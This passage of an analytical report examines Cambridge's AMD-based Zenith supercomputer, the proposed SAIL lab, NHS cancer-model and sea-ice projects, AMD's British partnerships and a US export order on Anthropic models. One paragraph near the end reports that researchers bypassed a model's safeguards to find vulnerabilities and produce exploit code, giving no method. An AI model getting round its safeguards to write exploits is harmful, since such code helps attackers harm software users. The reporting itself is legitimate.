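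How easily a customer can switch supplier depends on how much of this retesting and retuning is needed, as well as on prices, contracts and staff skills. Even a customer who stays with AMD will have to do some of it, because the company's next large accelerator, the MI455X, has a different instruction set from the MI355X and runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do. Kernels tuned for Zenith will need more work and separate tests. Most PyTorch programs should carry over once AMD and the PyTorch developers have done that work.

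### Can an AMD lab offer a choice?

AMD argues that its open approach will give organisations "long-term choice". Meta's experience supports this. The company uses accelerators from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own, partly to reduce costs and avoid dependence on one supplier. Models that can run on AMD chips now make up more than 60% of its production model types, weighted by the computing they use. Meta can therefore move work between chips when prices or supplies change.

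But Meta gets this choice by keeping its programs working on chips from several makers and comparing the results. A lab with only AMD hardware could help a hospital leave Nvidia, but it couldn't show that the hospital could later leave AMD. Over several years, engineers would probably tune the hospital's software for AMD, just as earlier programmers tuned theirs for Nvidia, and that could make the code expensive to move even if all of it were open source.

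SAIL could avoid this without buying a second supercomputer. If the funders agreed, it could run each important program on both Zenith and the Nvidia-based Isambard-AI, and publish the speed, the cost and any difference in the answers. Meta trained tens of models on both AMD and Nvidia chips and found that their final training losses, a measure of error, were within 0.3% of each other. A hospital would want a similar comparison using its own scans.

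AMD would benefit from such tests too. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that its engineers were short of stable machines for testing software, especially across several nodes. AMD had also missed its target for the automatic tests that block faulty changes to vLLM, partly because managers had moved test machines to other work. Cambridge has a multi-node AMD system with real users, and AMD needs to find and fix problems like the torchrun fault there before a hospital depends on the software.

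## First uses: cancer models and sea-ice forecasts

At Zenith's launch, two research groups described their plans for the machine. One intends to train cancer models on NHS records, and the other already forecasts Arctic sea ice. Munson presents both as work on Zenith, and neither is a SAIL project so far, but they show what kind of help the lab might offer. The cancer models depend on confidential records that are hard to bring to a supercomputer. The ice forecasts use open data but have to keep working when the supply of that data changes.

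### The NHS cancer models

The cancer programme is called MOSAIC, the Multimodal Oncology Sovereign AI Collaboration. King's College London's *AI Centre to harness newly-launched Supercomputer's power to drive AI healthcare innovation* (2026) lists its partners as the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare (which King's leads with Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust), the University of Cambridge, Cambridge University Hospitals, and other NHS trusts that it doesn't name. The trusts are to supply the data and Cambridge the computing. According to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Trust welcomes enhanced AI power to benefit healthcare*, the AI Centre's job is to make sure the NHS can use the supercomputer responsibly and securely.

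The partners want to build foundation models that hospitals could adapt to diagnose patients, choose treatments and predict outcomes. They also hope to license the models to drug developers.

A multimodal model learns from several kinds of data about the same patient. *Foundation model embeddings for multimodal oncology data integration* (Menon, Mahajan and Powell, 2026) lists clinical records, pathology images, radiology scans and molecular profiles, which hospitals mostly keep in separate systems. One way to combine them is to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. For example, a large pathology slide might measure 100,000 pixels on each side and take up 30 gigabytes uncompressed. If a network cuts it into tiles of 256 × 256 pixels and summarises each tile with 1,024 16-bit numbers, the summaries take up about 0.3 gigabytes. A second network can then learn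 how patterns in the slide relate to the patient's scans, mutations and later history.

A model can learn from the history by predicting what happens next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at UCL and King's took this approach with Foresight. They trained it on NHS records for 57 million people in England, with personal information removed, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. MOSAIC's partners have not said whether they will use the same method.

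Much of a patient's history is in letters and notes. OneLondon's *OncoLlama* (2025) describes how Joe Zhang, who presented MOSAIC at the launch, and other AI Centre staff use language models to turn cancer notes into structured data. Guy's and St Thomas' alone has 400 million documents. If each had 1,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 5.6 × 10²¹ calculations to process them all. That would take about 1,600 hours on one Zenith accelerator sustaining 10¹⁵ calculations a second, well within a standard award of 10,000 hours.

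So obtaining and preparing the records is probably a bigger obstacle to this part of the work than computing power. A separate initiative to open decades of NHS cancer data to AI research, co-led by Queen Mary University of London, has a budget of £43.6 million, which is more than the budget for the whole expansion that produced Zenith.

*From Task-Specific Tools to Generalist Models* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) covers a review that favours general cancer models of this kind. The reviewers warn, however, that processing more data does not guarantee a tool clinicians can use.

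MOSAIC is at an early stage. In June, the University of Cambridge said that researchers "are beginning to build" the models, and in July King's College London still described the work in the future tense. Neither gave the size of the models, the number of records or any results. Cambridge University Hospitals says Zenith could use "data from millions of cancer cases", but does not say that the data is already on the machine.

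### How patient records could reach Zenith

A hospital would start by removing names and addresses and replacing each NHS number with a code, so that records of the same patient still match. It would also have to search the text of letters and the labels inside scan files for these details.

This makes patients harder to recognise but doesn't make them anonymous. For ages up to 80, date of birth, sex and postcode district give about 175 million combinations (29,200 dates × 2 sexes × 3,000 districts), and Britain has about 69 million people. If people were evenly distributed, about two-thirds of them would have a unique combination. Keeping only the year of birth would put each person in a group of about 140, but a rare cancer could still identify someone.

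Because of this risk, the researchers also need approval. In England, an ethics committee reviews the project, and the hospitals decide whether to release the data and for what purpose. The researchers need further legal approval to use identifiable records without patients' consent.

The approved data can then go into a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure space for research. DARE UK, a UKRI programme for research with sensitive data, bases these environments on the "Five Safes": safe projects, people, data, settings and outputs. Tighter control of one can allow more freedom in another. For instance, researchers in a very secure setting might work with more detailed records.

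Zenith isn't a safe setting by default. As Madge, in *FRIDGE*, points out, supercomputers are shared systems that engineers design for speed, with few controls on data going in or out. FRIDGE is a project led by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to extend an existing TRE into part of a supercomputer. O’Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, sets out the steps:

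1. Cambridge cuts off a group of computers from the internet and the rest of the machine, and gives control of them to the organisation that runs the TRE, such as King's.
2. King's sets up those computers as part of its own environment, under its existing rules.
3. King's opens a secure tunnel between the two parts, which can then communicate only with each other.

A researcher would keep working in the King's environment and send large jobs through the tunnel. Results would come back the same way, and staff would check them before release. DARE UK's *FRIDGE* reports a working prototype based on Kubernetes, the container software that StackHPC also uses. Kubernetes should make the system easier to move between hardware from different makers.

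The team designed FRIDGE for Dawn and Isambard-AI. A follow-up project, described in DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE*, has 12 months and £487,300 to connect the Turing and King's environments to the same two machines. It will test the connection on heart scans, brain scans and breast cancer slides. Since Zenith has replaced Dawn, somebody will have to repeat the security tests there. This would be a well-defined first job for SAIL, and AMD lists trusted research environments among the lab's interests.

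### Privacy objections

O'Reilly acknowledges that Cambridge's staff would be technically able to look inside the section that King's controlled, although doing so would be unlawful and would break the hosting agreement. That may be too great a risk for the most sensitive records. O'Reilly proposes confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and the machine's operator doesn't have the key. The hospital can also get a signed report from the chip of the software it is running before sending any data. Both accelerators and ordinary processors have to support this, and in February O'Reilly's team was still evaluating which accelerators did.

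The finished model may also retain details about individual patients. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much any one patient's data can change the model during training and by adding random noise. Including or leaving out one patient then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the researchers choose. For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.1. A smaller ε protects patients better but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, especially for rare cancers.

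The partners could instead keep the model inside the secure environment and let users send it questions. That would complicate MOSAIC's licensing plan, since a drug company would probably want its own copy to combine with confidential research.

Patients may also object to what their records are used for, however secure the system is. Someone who is happy for a hospital to learn from their records may not want a company to profit from the result. In 2025, NHS England paused Foresight after GPs' representatives objected that it used records released for research on Covid-19. MOSAIC's partners would be wise to publish the licensing terms, including who would receive the money, before they train a model.

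### Training without moving the records

Federated training leaves each hospital's records where they are. The AI Centre already has a platform for this, FLIP, which it developed with the company deepc and others. According to King's College London's *Securing patient data in large-scale AI healthcare development* (2026), hospitals using FLIP keep control of their data and approvals, and anyone may use and change the software. The AI Centre says four large London trusts have installed it.

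In the usual method, a coordinator sends a copy of the model to every hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns the changed parameters. The coordinator averages them, weighting each hospital by its number of patients, and sends out the updated model for another round. Suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients return values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 for one parameter. The new shared value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

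The pharmaphorum opinion piece *AI could save the NHS, but risks sharing private patient data* recommends federated training to avoid exposing raw records. It also mentions a cyberattack that led to the postponement of more than 1,000 operations and 3,000 appointments. Federated training avoids creating another large store of data for criminals to attack, but it doesn't protect hospitals' existing systems.

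The returned parameters can also reveal information about the records used to train them. Hospitals can hide their individual updates by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total, so the coordinator can calculate only the average.

The drawback for MOSAIC is that each hospital would need its own accelerators, and Zenith would do little except the averaging. Each round would also require sending 14 gigabytes to and from each hospital for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. As a compromise, the partners could train the main model on Zenith, using data in a secure environment, and then adapt it inside the hospitals with FLIP. They have not said which arrangement they prefer.

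### Forecasting sea ice with IceNet

IceNet is much further along than MOSAIC. The British Antarctic Survey and the Alan Turing Institute lead the project, which began in 2019 and began using Dawn soon after the machine started running. Ships can use its sea-ice forecasts to plan routes, and conservationists can use them to prepare for animal migrations that depend on the ice.

In *Seasonal Arctic sea ice forecasting with probabilistic deep learning*, Andersson, Hosking and colleagues (2021) treated forecasting as a task of turning images into other images. They divided the region into a grid of 432 × 432 cells, each 25 kilometres across. Their network receives 50 layers of data, including recent ice cover, temperature, wind and a forecast that continues the past trend. For each cell, it estimates the probability of open water, partial ice and full ice in each of the next six months.

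The satellite record covered only 41 years, so the researchers first trained the network on 2,220 years of simulated climate. They then trained it on observations from 1979 to 2011. Each forecast is the average of the outputs of 25 networks that started from different random values.

The researchers compared IceNet with SEAS5, a leading physical model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for 2012 to 2020. A cell counted as ice if ice covered more than 15% of it. They scored each forecast by the percentage of cells it classified correctly, excluding cells where ice had never occurred in that month.

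SEAS5 was generally more accurate one month ahead, but IceNet was more accurate on average from two months onwards. For September forecasts made three months in advance, IceNet beat SEAS5 in seven of the nine years. It also beat the simple trend by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Each point in September represents 120,000 square kilometres of sea, so IceNet misclassified about 250,000 square kilometres less than the trend did, slightly more than the area of the United Kingdom. For March forecasts made in October, it beat the trend by only 0.3 points.

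These margins are more informative than the "almost 95 per cent" accuracy two months ahead reported in The Engineer's *Artificial intelligence to predict Arctic sea ice loss*, because many cells are easy to predict. The comparison still calls for some caution. The researchers had used the years 2012 to 2017 to tune IceNet, though its accuracy was only 0.13 points lower in the later, unseen years. They also gave SEAS5 only a simple correction for its usual errors, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

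The original IceNet's 25 networks could be trained on one workstation graphics card. Each took about a day of initial training and up to two more hours on the observations, so training all 25 took roughly 27 days. The trained model produced a forecast in less than ten seconds. Scott Hosking, who leads the project, told the University of Cambridge that the team can run the model on a laptop aboard a ship. But the Arctic is warming quickly, so past data becomes a poorer guide and the team has to retrain the model regularly, which Dawn made faster.

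Zenith's contribution is unclear. Munson reports "further gains in accuracy" from retraining but gives no figure and doesn't say which forecasts improved. Munson made the claim two months before Cambridge opened Zenith to early users, so the team must have had earlier access. Any improvement could have come from newer data or changes to the network, which the team might also have tried on Dawn.

British Antarctic Survey's later *Rapid Polar Sea Ice Decline Overview* reports more modest results for IceNet than those from 2021. The researchers tested it in both hemispheres for 2007, 2018 and 2023. It consistently beat the trend one or two months ahead, but results were mixed for longer forecasts. Adding ocean data such as saltiness and ice thickness didn't help in preliminary tests. These findings give less reason to rely on IceNet several months ahead, though they don't overturn the original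 comparison, which used different years and a physical model.

IceNet's ice data came from US satellite sources that stopped supplying it in 2025. The replacement data divides the region into cells 6.25 kilometres across, giving 16 times as many cells as before. Training on these finer maps takes much more computation, so Zenith should be useful. The replacement data also starts in 2001 instead of 1979, and the researchers don't yet know whether the shorter record will make the forecasts worse.

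### From research result to working service

A sea-ice model that works on archived data may do worse in daily use, when it has to rely on weather forecasts that contain errors. Researchers often train these models on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. To address this problem, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Neural Modeling of Daily Arctic Sea-Ice Concentration Evolution*, train their model on reanalysis first and then adapt it to forecasts.

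SAIL could run the old and new versions of IceNet side by side for a whole season, using only the data available each day. It could record late or missing forecasts as well as wrong ones. ECMWF's *Towards an ML-based Earth system model* describes a machine-learning model of sea ice that ECMWF is developing, so SEAS5 is no longer the only useful comparison.

Medical tools need stronger evidence. Suppose a breast screening tool finds 90% of cancers. Measuring that rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 860 cancers. If 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a trial needs about 108,000 women. A trial that compares different ways of reading the scans needs more women. The NHS has just begun recruiting for one such trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest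 AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

A lab could find 860 past cancers in hospital archives much more quickly, and use them to reject a poor tool before a trial. But old scans can't show how doctors will respond to the tool's advice. Researchers have to study that in working hospitals, as they did in the study described in the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026).

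Developers also have to satisfy medical device rules, which may change while MOSAIC's models are in development. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received 761 responses to its call for evidence on regulating healthcare AI. HTN's *Supercomputer in Cambridge launches to support health data studies and AI development* reports that 73% of respondents thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence too weak. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent doctors or patients generally. The MHRA also plans a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI used in developing medicines. It might help a company that licensed a MOSAIC model, but not a hospital that wanted to use one for diagnosis.

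Cambridge has already brought a cancer tool, OSAIRIS, into routine care. It prepares scans for radiotherapy, and doctors at Addenbrooke's Hospital use it for prostate and head and neck cancers. Specialists using it can plan treatment about two and a half times as fast as they could alone, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *AI cuts waiting times for cancer patients in NHS first*. SAIL would therefore need to make bringing such tools into routine care quicker or cheaper for other hospitals, particularly those without a university research team.

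Such a service could use a 7-billion-parameter model, which would fit in an eighth of a Zenith accelerator. At the earlier estimate of £1.80 per GPU hour for equipment, running it there for a year would cost about £2,000. Staff would cost far more, because someone has to update the model, watch for errors and respond when it fails. The Cambridge Cancer Research Hospital, due to open in 2029, hopes to give doctors AI advice during treatment decisions, so the hospital would also need a backup.

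NHS England's *AI tool for proactive CVD prevention* (2026), a London case study on heart disease, notes that savings from a tool can come in later years and go to organisations other than the one that paid for it. It suggests paying for tools according to their results. SAIL could help by measuring how much staff time a tool saves and how much support it needs, so that a hospital could estimate the full cost before signing a contract.

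## Other British arrangements: AMD's agreements and Isambard-AI

SAIL is one of several partnerships that AMD announced in Britain in the summer of 2026. The others involve Imperial College London, the network company Oriole, and an AI lab led by Oxford. Comparing them shows which gaps in SAIL's announcement are normal for AMD. Isambard-AI, the Nvidia-based supercomputer in Bristol, has served researchers and companies for more than a year, so there is evidence of what they do with it.

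### AMD's £2 billion plan

At London Tech Week on 8 June, AMD (2026) announced that it planned to invest up to £2 billion in Britain over five years. The full amount would average £400 million a year, but "up to" sets no minimum. The summary at the top of AMD's release and ITPro's *The United Kingdom has the talent, research excellence and ambition* both leave out "up to".

AMD didn't divide the £2 billion by year or by project. The British public is paying most of the known prices for the projects in AMD's release. The government's £36 million for the Cambridge expansion and £45 million for Sunrise bought machines with AMD chips, so they brought AMD revenue, though the company may also have contributed discounts or engineers' time. The £50 million for the lab where Oriole is working is also public money. AMD's only contribution with a published value is up to £5 million of computing for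 Oxford, or 0.25% of the £2 billion. AMD announced this contribution two months later and didn't say whether it counted towards the plan.

The remainder could take several forms. *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD will take direct stakes in British start-ups, which AMD's release doesn't mention. Some of the money could also go on salaries. According to Electronic Specifier's *AMD commits up to £2Bn to accelerate AI in the UK*, Lisa Su said that AMD had significantly expanded its engineering in Britain over the previous five years. A thousand engineers costing £150,000 a year each would account for £750 million of the plan over five years. This spending would be good for British engineering, but it wouldn't give any university more computing.

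On the same day, the cloud company Nebius pledged about £1.7 billion for three installations of Nvidia equipment. Dina puts their power at 65 megawatts, 46 times that of Sunrise. Anyone will be able to check whether Nebius has built them, but AMD's plan has no comparable list of things to deliver.

### Imperial, Oriole and Oxford

AMD (2026) announced the Imperial partnership along with the £2 billion plan. It covers research ranging from engineering design and climate models to brain imaging and epidemiology. The partners intend to look for ways to make scientific programs and AI models run better on AMD chips and ROCm. They will also "explore" giving students, researchers and start-ups access to computing and technical advice through workshops, internships and pilot programmes in west London. The announcement gives no sum, duration or quantity of hardware. SAIL's announcement is similar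 in this respect, although Cambridge has two AMD machines on which work could begin.

The work with Oriole is more concrete. It supports the Scaling Inference Lab of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that funds ambitious early-stage research. In most large AI machines, data travels between servers as light in optical fibres. At each switch, equipment converts the light into electrical signals, the switch routes them, and more equipment converts them back into light. Oriole's PRISM network sets up an unbroken path of light between accelerators, without electronic switches.

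These paths have to change very quickly. Some older optical switches use moving mirrors, which can take around 10 milliseconds to change position, long enough for a link as fast as Zenith's to carry 500 megabytes. Oriole's equipment switches in nanoseconds, and the same link carries only 50 bytes in a nanosecond.

Oriole Networks' *Oriole to Deploy World’s First AI System with Pure Photonic Network* (2026) claims that PRISM cuts the network core's power use by 81% and accelerators' idle time from 60% to less than 1%. If the idle-time figure is right, the same accelerators could do about two and a half times as much work, though an operator whose accelerators were already busy would gain much less. The power saving applies only to the network core, so if the core used 10% of a data centre's electricity, the total would fall by about 8%. Oriole is a young company that has raised about $35 million,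 according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is its first commercial deployment, and it provides a needed test of these claims outside the company's own lab.

In this collaboration, AMD supplies processors and accelerators, and helps to develop and run models of large networks. The collaboration had lasted more than a year by June. The work is also relevant to a weakness at Cambridge, where Nvidia's network connects AMD's accelerators. Oriole Networks says PRISM works with any maker's accelerators and plans a wider rollout in 2027. Testing PRISM in a working research cluster would be a good project for SAIL, as long as it didn't just repeat ARIA's tests.

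The Oxford agreement of 12 August concerns the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), where Jakob Foerster leads researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial. They hope to find ways to train models without backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each parameter should change. They also plan to study robots and groups of AI agents that make discoveries together.

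In a memorandum of understanding, AMD (2026) agreed to "explore providing" up to £5 million of computing during the lab's first 18 months. That would be about 2.8 million GPU hours at the £1.80 an hour estimated earlier for Zenith's equipment, enough to run 211 accelerators for the full 18 months. It would be fewer hours if AMD valued the time at commercial cloud prices.

The computing could come from AMD's own systems, cloud companies, donated hardware or "public-sector partnerships". Such partnerships might provide time on a machine already bought with public money, in which case part of AMD's £5 million would be a public contribution. The same could be true if SAIL ran on Zenith.

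| Arrangement | Money | Duration | AMD's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAIL | Not published | Not published | Support for a lab that Cambridge hosts |
| Imperial | Not published | Not published | Possible software tuning, access to computing, and training |
| Oriole and ARIA | £50 million of backing for ARIA's whole lab; AMD's share not published | Over a year so far; no end date published | Processors, accelerators and technical help |
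| BOLD | Up to £5 million of computing | 18 months from the lab's launch | Possible computing, software help and publication of improvements |

AMD usually announces British partnerships without giving a budget. But the Oxford memorandum shows that the company can publish a ceiling and a period while the partners are still exploring what to do, so SAIL's early stage doesn't fully explain the missing figures. Perhaps AMD's contribution at Cambridge will be mostly staff time, which is harder to price than computing. Even then, the partners could publish the number of engineers and how long they will stay.

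The Oxford agreement has another term that would suit SAIL. AMD would help researchers release their software and tests, and would add improvements to the public versions of open-source programs. A fix made for one Cambridge hospital would then help AMD users elsewhere. AMD listed SAIL among its existing British work in the August release, so it evidently still considered the lab an active project two months after announcing it.

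### What the companies gain

AMD is trying to become a strong second choice in a market that Nvidia leads. Its main disadvantage is that more people know how to use Nvidia's CUDA software than AMD's equivalent, ROCm. Universities can help with this, because a student who learns ROCm at Imperial may later choose AMD hardware for an employer, or at least not rule it out.

A public machine is also useful for sales. A hospital board nervous about leaving Nvidia can visit Cambridge and ask the staff how AMD's chips have performed. The IET's *UK sovereign AI lab to be hosted at the University of Cambridge* describes SAIL's planned infrastructure as "built using AMD technologies", so any successful project there would also demonstrate AMD's products.

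The British government plans to buy a lot of computing. Public investment will reach up to £2 billion by 2030, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, the same maximum as AMD's plan. At London Tech Week the government announced £400 million for specialist AI chips, and ITPro reports £750 million for a new national AI supercomputer. These sums may overlap. EPCC, the national supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, is also helping to choose the supplier of the next national supercomputer, which should enter service in early 2028 (EPCC, 2026). If AMD's British partnerships brought it extra sales equal to 1% of £2 billion, that £20 million would be four times the maximum for Oxford.

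HPE, which supplied Isambard-AI, is Dell's direct rival in British public supercomputing. Dell benefits from SAIL if the lab's users later buy Dell servers, whichever chips are inside.

### What the public gains

The public sector's largest potential gain is a lower price. If a credible second supplier led Nvidia to take 5% off a £750 million purchase, the government would save £37.5 million, slightly more than the whole Cambridge expansion cost. But the threat to buy from AMD is credible only if important programs already run well on its hardware. Testing whether they do would be one of the most valuable things SAIL could do.

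Cambridge's researchers got the MI355X sooner than most, but they also ran into early faults, such as the one in PyTorch's launcher.

Help from AMD's engineers may be worth more than a discount. They know the chips in detail and can get changes into ROCm, which a university programmer might spend months trying to do. But this help lasts only as long as AMD pays for it, so the length of the agreement matters. The university would be wise to have its own staff work alongside AMD's, so that some of the knowledge stays at Cambridge.

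SAIL would also have a conflict of interest if a public body asked it which hardware to buy, since two of the lab's three partners could supply it. Procurement law requires public buyers to make sure that a company that helped them prepare a purchase doesn't gain an unfair advantage. SAIL could reduce the risk by publishing its test results.

### Isambard-AI

The government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which officially started in July 2025. The University of Bristol runs it in a prefabricated building at a science park on the edge of the city. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) describes a room about half the size of a tennis court. Isambard-AI is the obvious machine to compare with Zenith, since both belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR).

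| | Isambard-AI | Zenith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 5,448 from Nvidia | About 576 from AMD (estimate) |
| Server maker | HPE | Dell |
| Public funding | £225 million | £36 million |
| Linpack result, 64-bit | 216 petaflops | 34.77 petaflops |
| Theoretical peak, 16-bit | About 5,400 petaflops | About 1,450 petaflops |
| Funding per Linpack petaflop | £1.04 million | £1.04 million |
| Funding per 16-bit petaflop | £42,000 | £25,000 |

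The two machines cost the same per unit of measured 64-bit speed, while Zenith was about 40% cheaper per unit of theoretical 16-bit speed. This doesn't prove that AMD offered better value, because Zenith is a year newer and AI computing generally gets cheaper with time. Cambridge also had a data centre ready, while Bristol's £225 million probably helped to pay for the new building it needed.

The two machines differ less in governance than in hardware. UKRI decides who gets public computing time on both, rather than the universities or the chip makers. AMD's role in the national programme became more visible on 25 August, when the UK government added the company to its list of AIRR partners.

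SAIL could work differently, because a lab usually picks its own projects. It could then take on a promising hospital tool without waiting for a national competition. But this could also let suppliers favour the organisations most likely to become customers, unless Cambridge made the final decision.

### Who uses the Bristol machine

Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of its capacity, and Olson reports that about three-quarters of its time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies. At 90% use, it supplies about 43 million GPU hours a year, of which companies get nearly 11 million. That is twice what all of Zenith could supply if it had 576 accelerators. Each of Zenith's accelerators is about two and a half times as fast at 16-bit precision, so the companies' share of Isambard-AI is equivalent to more than four-fifths of Zenith's computing capacity.

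Keeping the machine so busy is good for taxpayers but bad for anyone who needs an immediate answer. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the length of an average job, where u is the share of time the server is busy. The average wait is one job length when the server is busy half the time and nine when it is busy 90% of the time. Waits are much shorter on a machine with thousands of accelerators, but they still grow quickly as it fills up. A hospital service at SAIL would therefore need some hardware that was often idle.

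Demand for Isambard-AI is high. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year, and says that every call for applications drew requests for more computing time than was available. But the time is free, so these requests don't show how much applicants would pay for it. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told Olson that some socially valuable projects would lose their places if users were charged.

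A May 2026 survey gives more direct evidence of the machine's value: 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work they couldn't have done without the free access. This suggests that the machine mostly isn't replacing computing that people would have bought anyway. But users have a good reason to say this, since they want the service to continue, and only a test could show whether they would have found another way. The survey also doesn't measure how much the extra work is worth.

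*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation that the government commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. The evaluation examined the early period of AIRR, when the programme consisted of Isambard-AI and Dawn. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity met demand during this period, but the consultants saw signs that it was beginning to run short. A companion report's central estimate is that Britain's AI computing investments return £6 for every £1 of public spending. The estimate was made early in the life of the machines, so it depends heavily on what the projects go on to produce.

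Forecasts of demand are less reliable. Salmon reports that another consultancy, Technopolis, estimates Britain needs 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand for advanced computing. Yet 33 billion hours would keep nearly 3.8 million accelerators running continuously, and 15% of that is about 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply. Either the percentage measures something other than GPU hours, or the total is far too high. SAIL's partners would learn more about demand by asking a few dozen hospitals and councils what they want to run.

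### Health research in Bristol

Isambard-AI's projects vary greatly in size. A Manchester team used 384 GPU hours, or two days on eight accelerators, to adapt a weather model to predict air pollution across Britain. The company Prima Mente received a million GPU hours, a fifth of what Zenith could supply in a year. Prima Mente is working with Imperial and 20 NHS trusts on models for finding signs of dementia in fragments of brain-cell material in the blood.

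According to the University of Bristol, Prima Mente's second model has 100 billion parameters and used 80 trillion tokens. Training would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ calculations by the rule of six calculations per parameter per token. A million hours on Isambard-AI, at 40% of each accelerator's 16-bit peak, would supply about 1.4 × 10²⁴, or 3% of that. The figures could be compatible if the model uses only a few of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, or if the company trained it on only part of the data. Otherwise the company must have had far more than a million hours of computing.

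Prima Mente chose British computing partly because it was handling sensitive NHS data. A team at King's College London has also used Isambard-AI, training a system on patients' data that helps pathologists find cancer and explains its reasoning. Researchers can therefore already train medical models on a public British supercomputer without SAIL. The lab would add more by making such work routine for hospitals that have no specialist company or university team to work with.

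### Cosine's model for banks and other companies

The London start-up Cosine is using Isambard-AI to train a language model called Lumen Sovereign. Covill (2026) reports in *AI firm uses Bristol supercomputer to train UK-controlled model for sensitive sectors* that customers will run the model entirely on their own systems, so their data need not leave those systems. Cosine leads a coalition that includes BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems, PwC and Thales. Several British finance and defence firms are helping to decide which tasks the model should handle and which security standards it should meet.

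Cosine plans to offer the model early in 2027. A bank could use it every day for confidential work, or keep it in reserve in case an American company withdraws its model. Keeping it in reserve would still cost money, because the bank would need accelerators to run it and staff to check regularly that it can take over.

Isambard-AI is small by the standards of the leading companies, although Covill calls Lumen Sovereign a "frontier" model. Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at one American site, about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. McIntosh-Smith has a more modest aim, and told Olson, "You can still build something that's good enough." Olson gives the example of a bank that wants to summarise internal reports and doesn't need a model that can do advanced mathematics.

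A bank can also download a Chinese model for free and run it on its own servers. Olson answers that customers get a say in what a British model learns to do. That is an advantage if Cosine trains it on tasks and British data that other developers neglect. But a bank could also adapt a downloaded model to its own work, at much lower cost than training a new one. Cosine will have to show that Lumen Sovereign does better than a model adapted this way, and it hasn't yet published such a comparison.

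SAIL could help with a later stage of projects like this. Cosine is training its model on Nvidia chips. Engineers at Cambridge could use a single Zenith node to check whether the model gives the same answers on AMD hardware and how many of a bank's staff each server could support.

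## The US export order of June 2026 and the meaning of "sovereign"

On 12 June 2026, two days after AMD and Cambridge announced SAIL, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest AI models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and British users lost access for nearly three weeks. The order did not affect AMD's chips or any machine in Cambridge, but it showed how quickly a foreign government can cut off technology that people in Britain use. Whether SAIL would be any safer depends on which part of the technology a foreign government tries to restrict.

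### The order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws.

The order to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern Time (10:21 pm in Britain), according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off Americans too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

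US officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but most of those models were public, so other researchers could check the comparison.

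How to prepare for another export order depends on the motive for this one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the export order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme security policy. A British hospital could protect itself against an attack on one company by keeping a second American model ready, but that would not help against a general policy. The later release of GPT-5.6 suggests that the policy was at least partly general. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially released the model only to a small set of approved customers, at the US government's request.

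### The British request

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports the reply as "zero chance", but that phrase comes from one unnamed source who spoke to the Telegraph and isn't an official refusal. On the record, a White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models.

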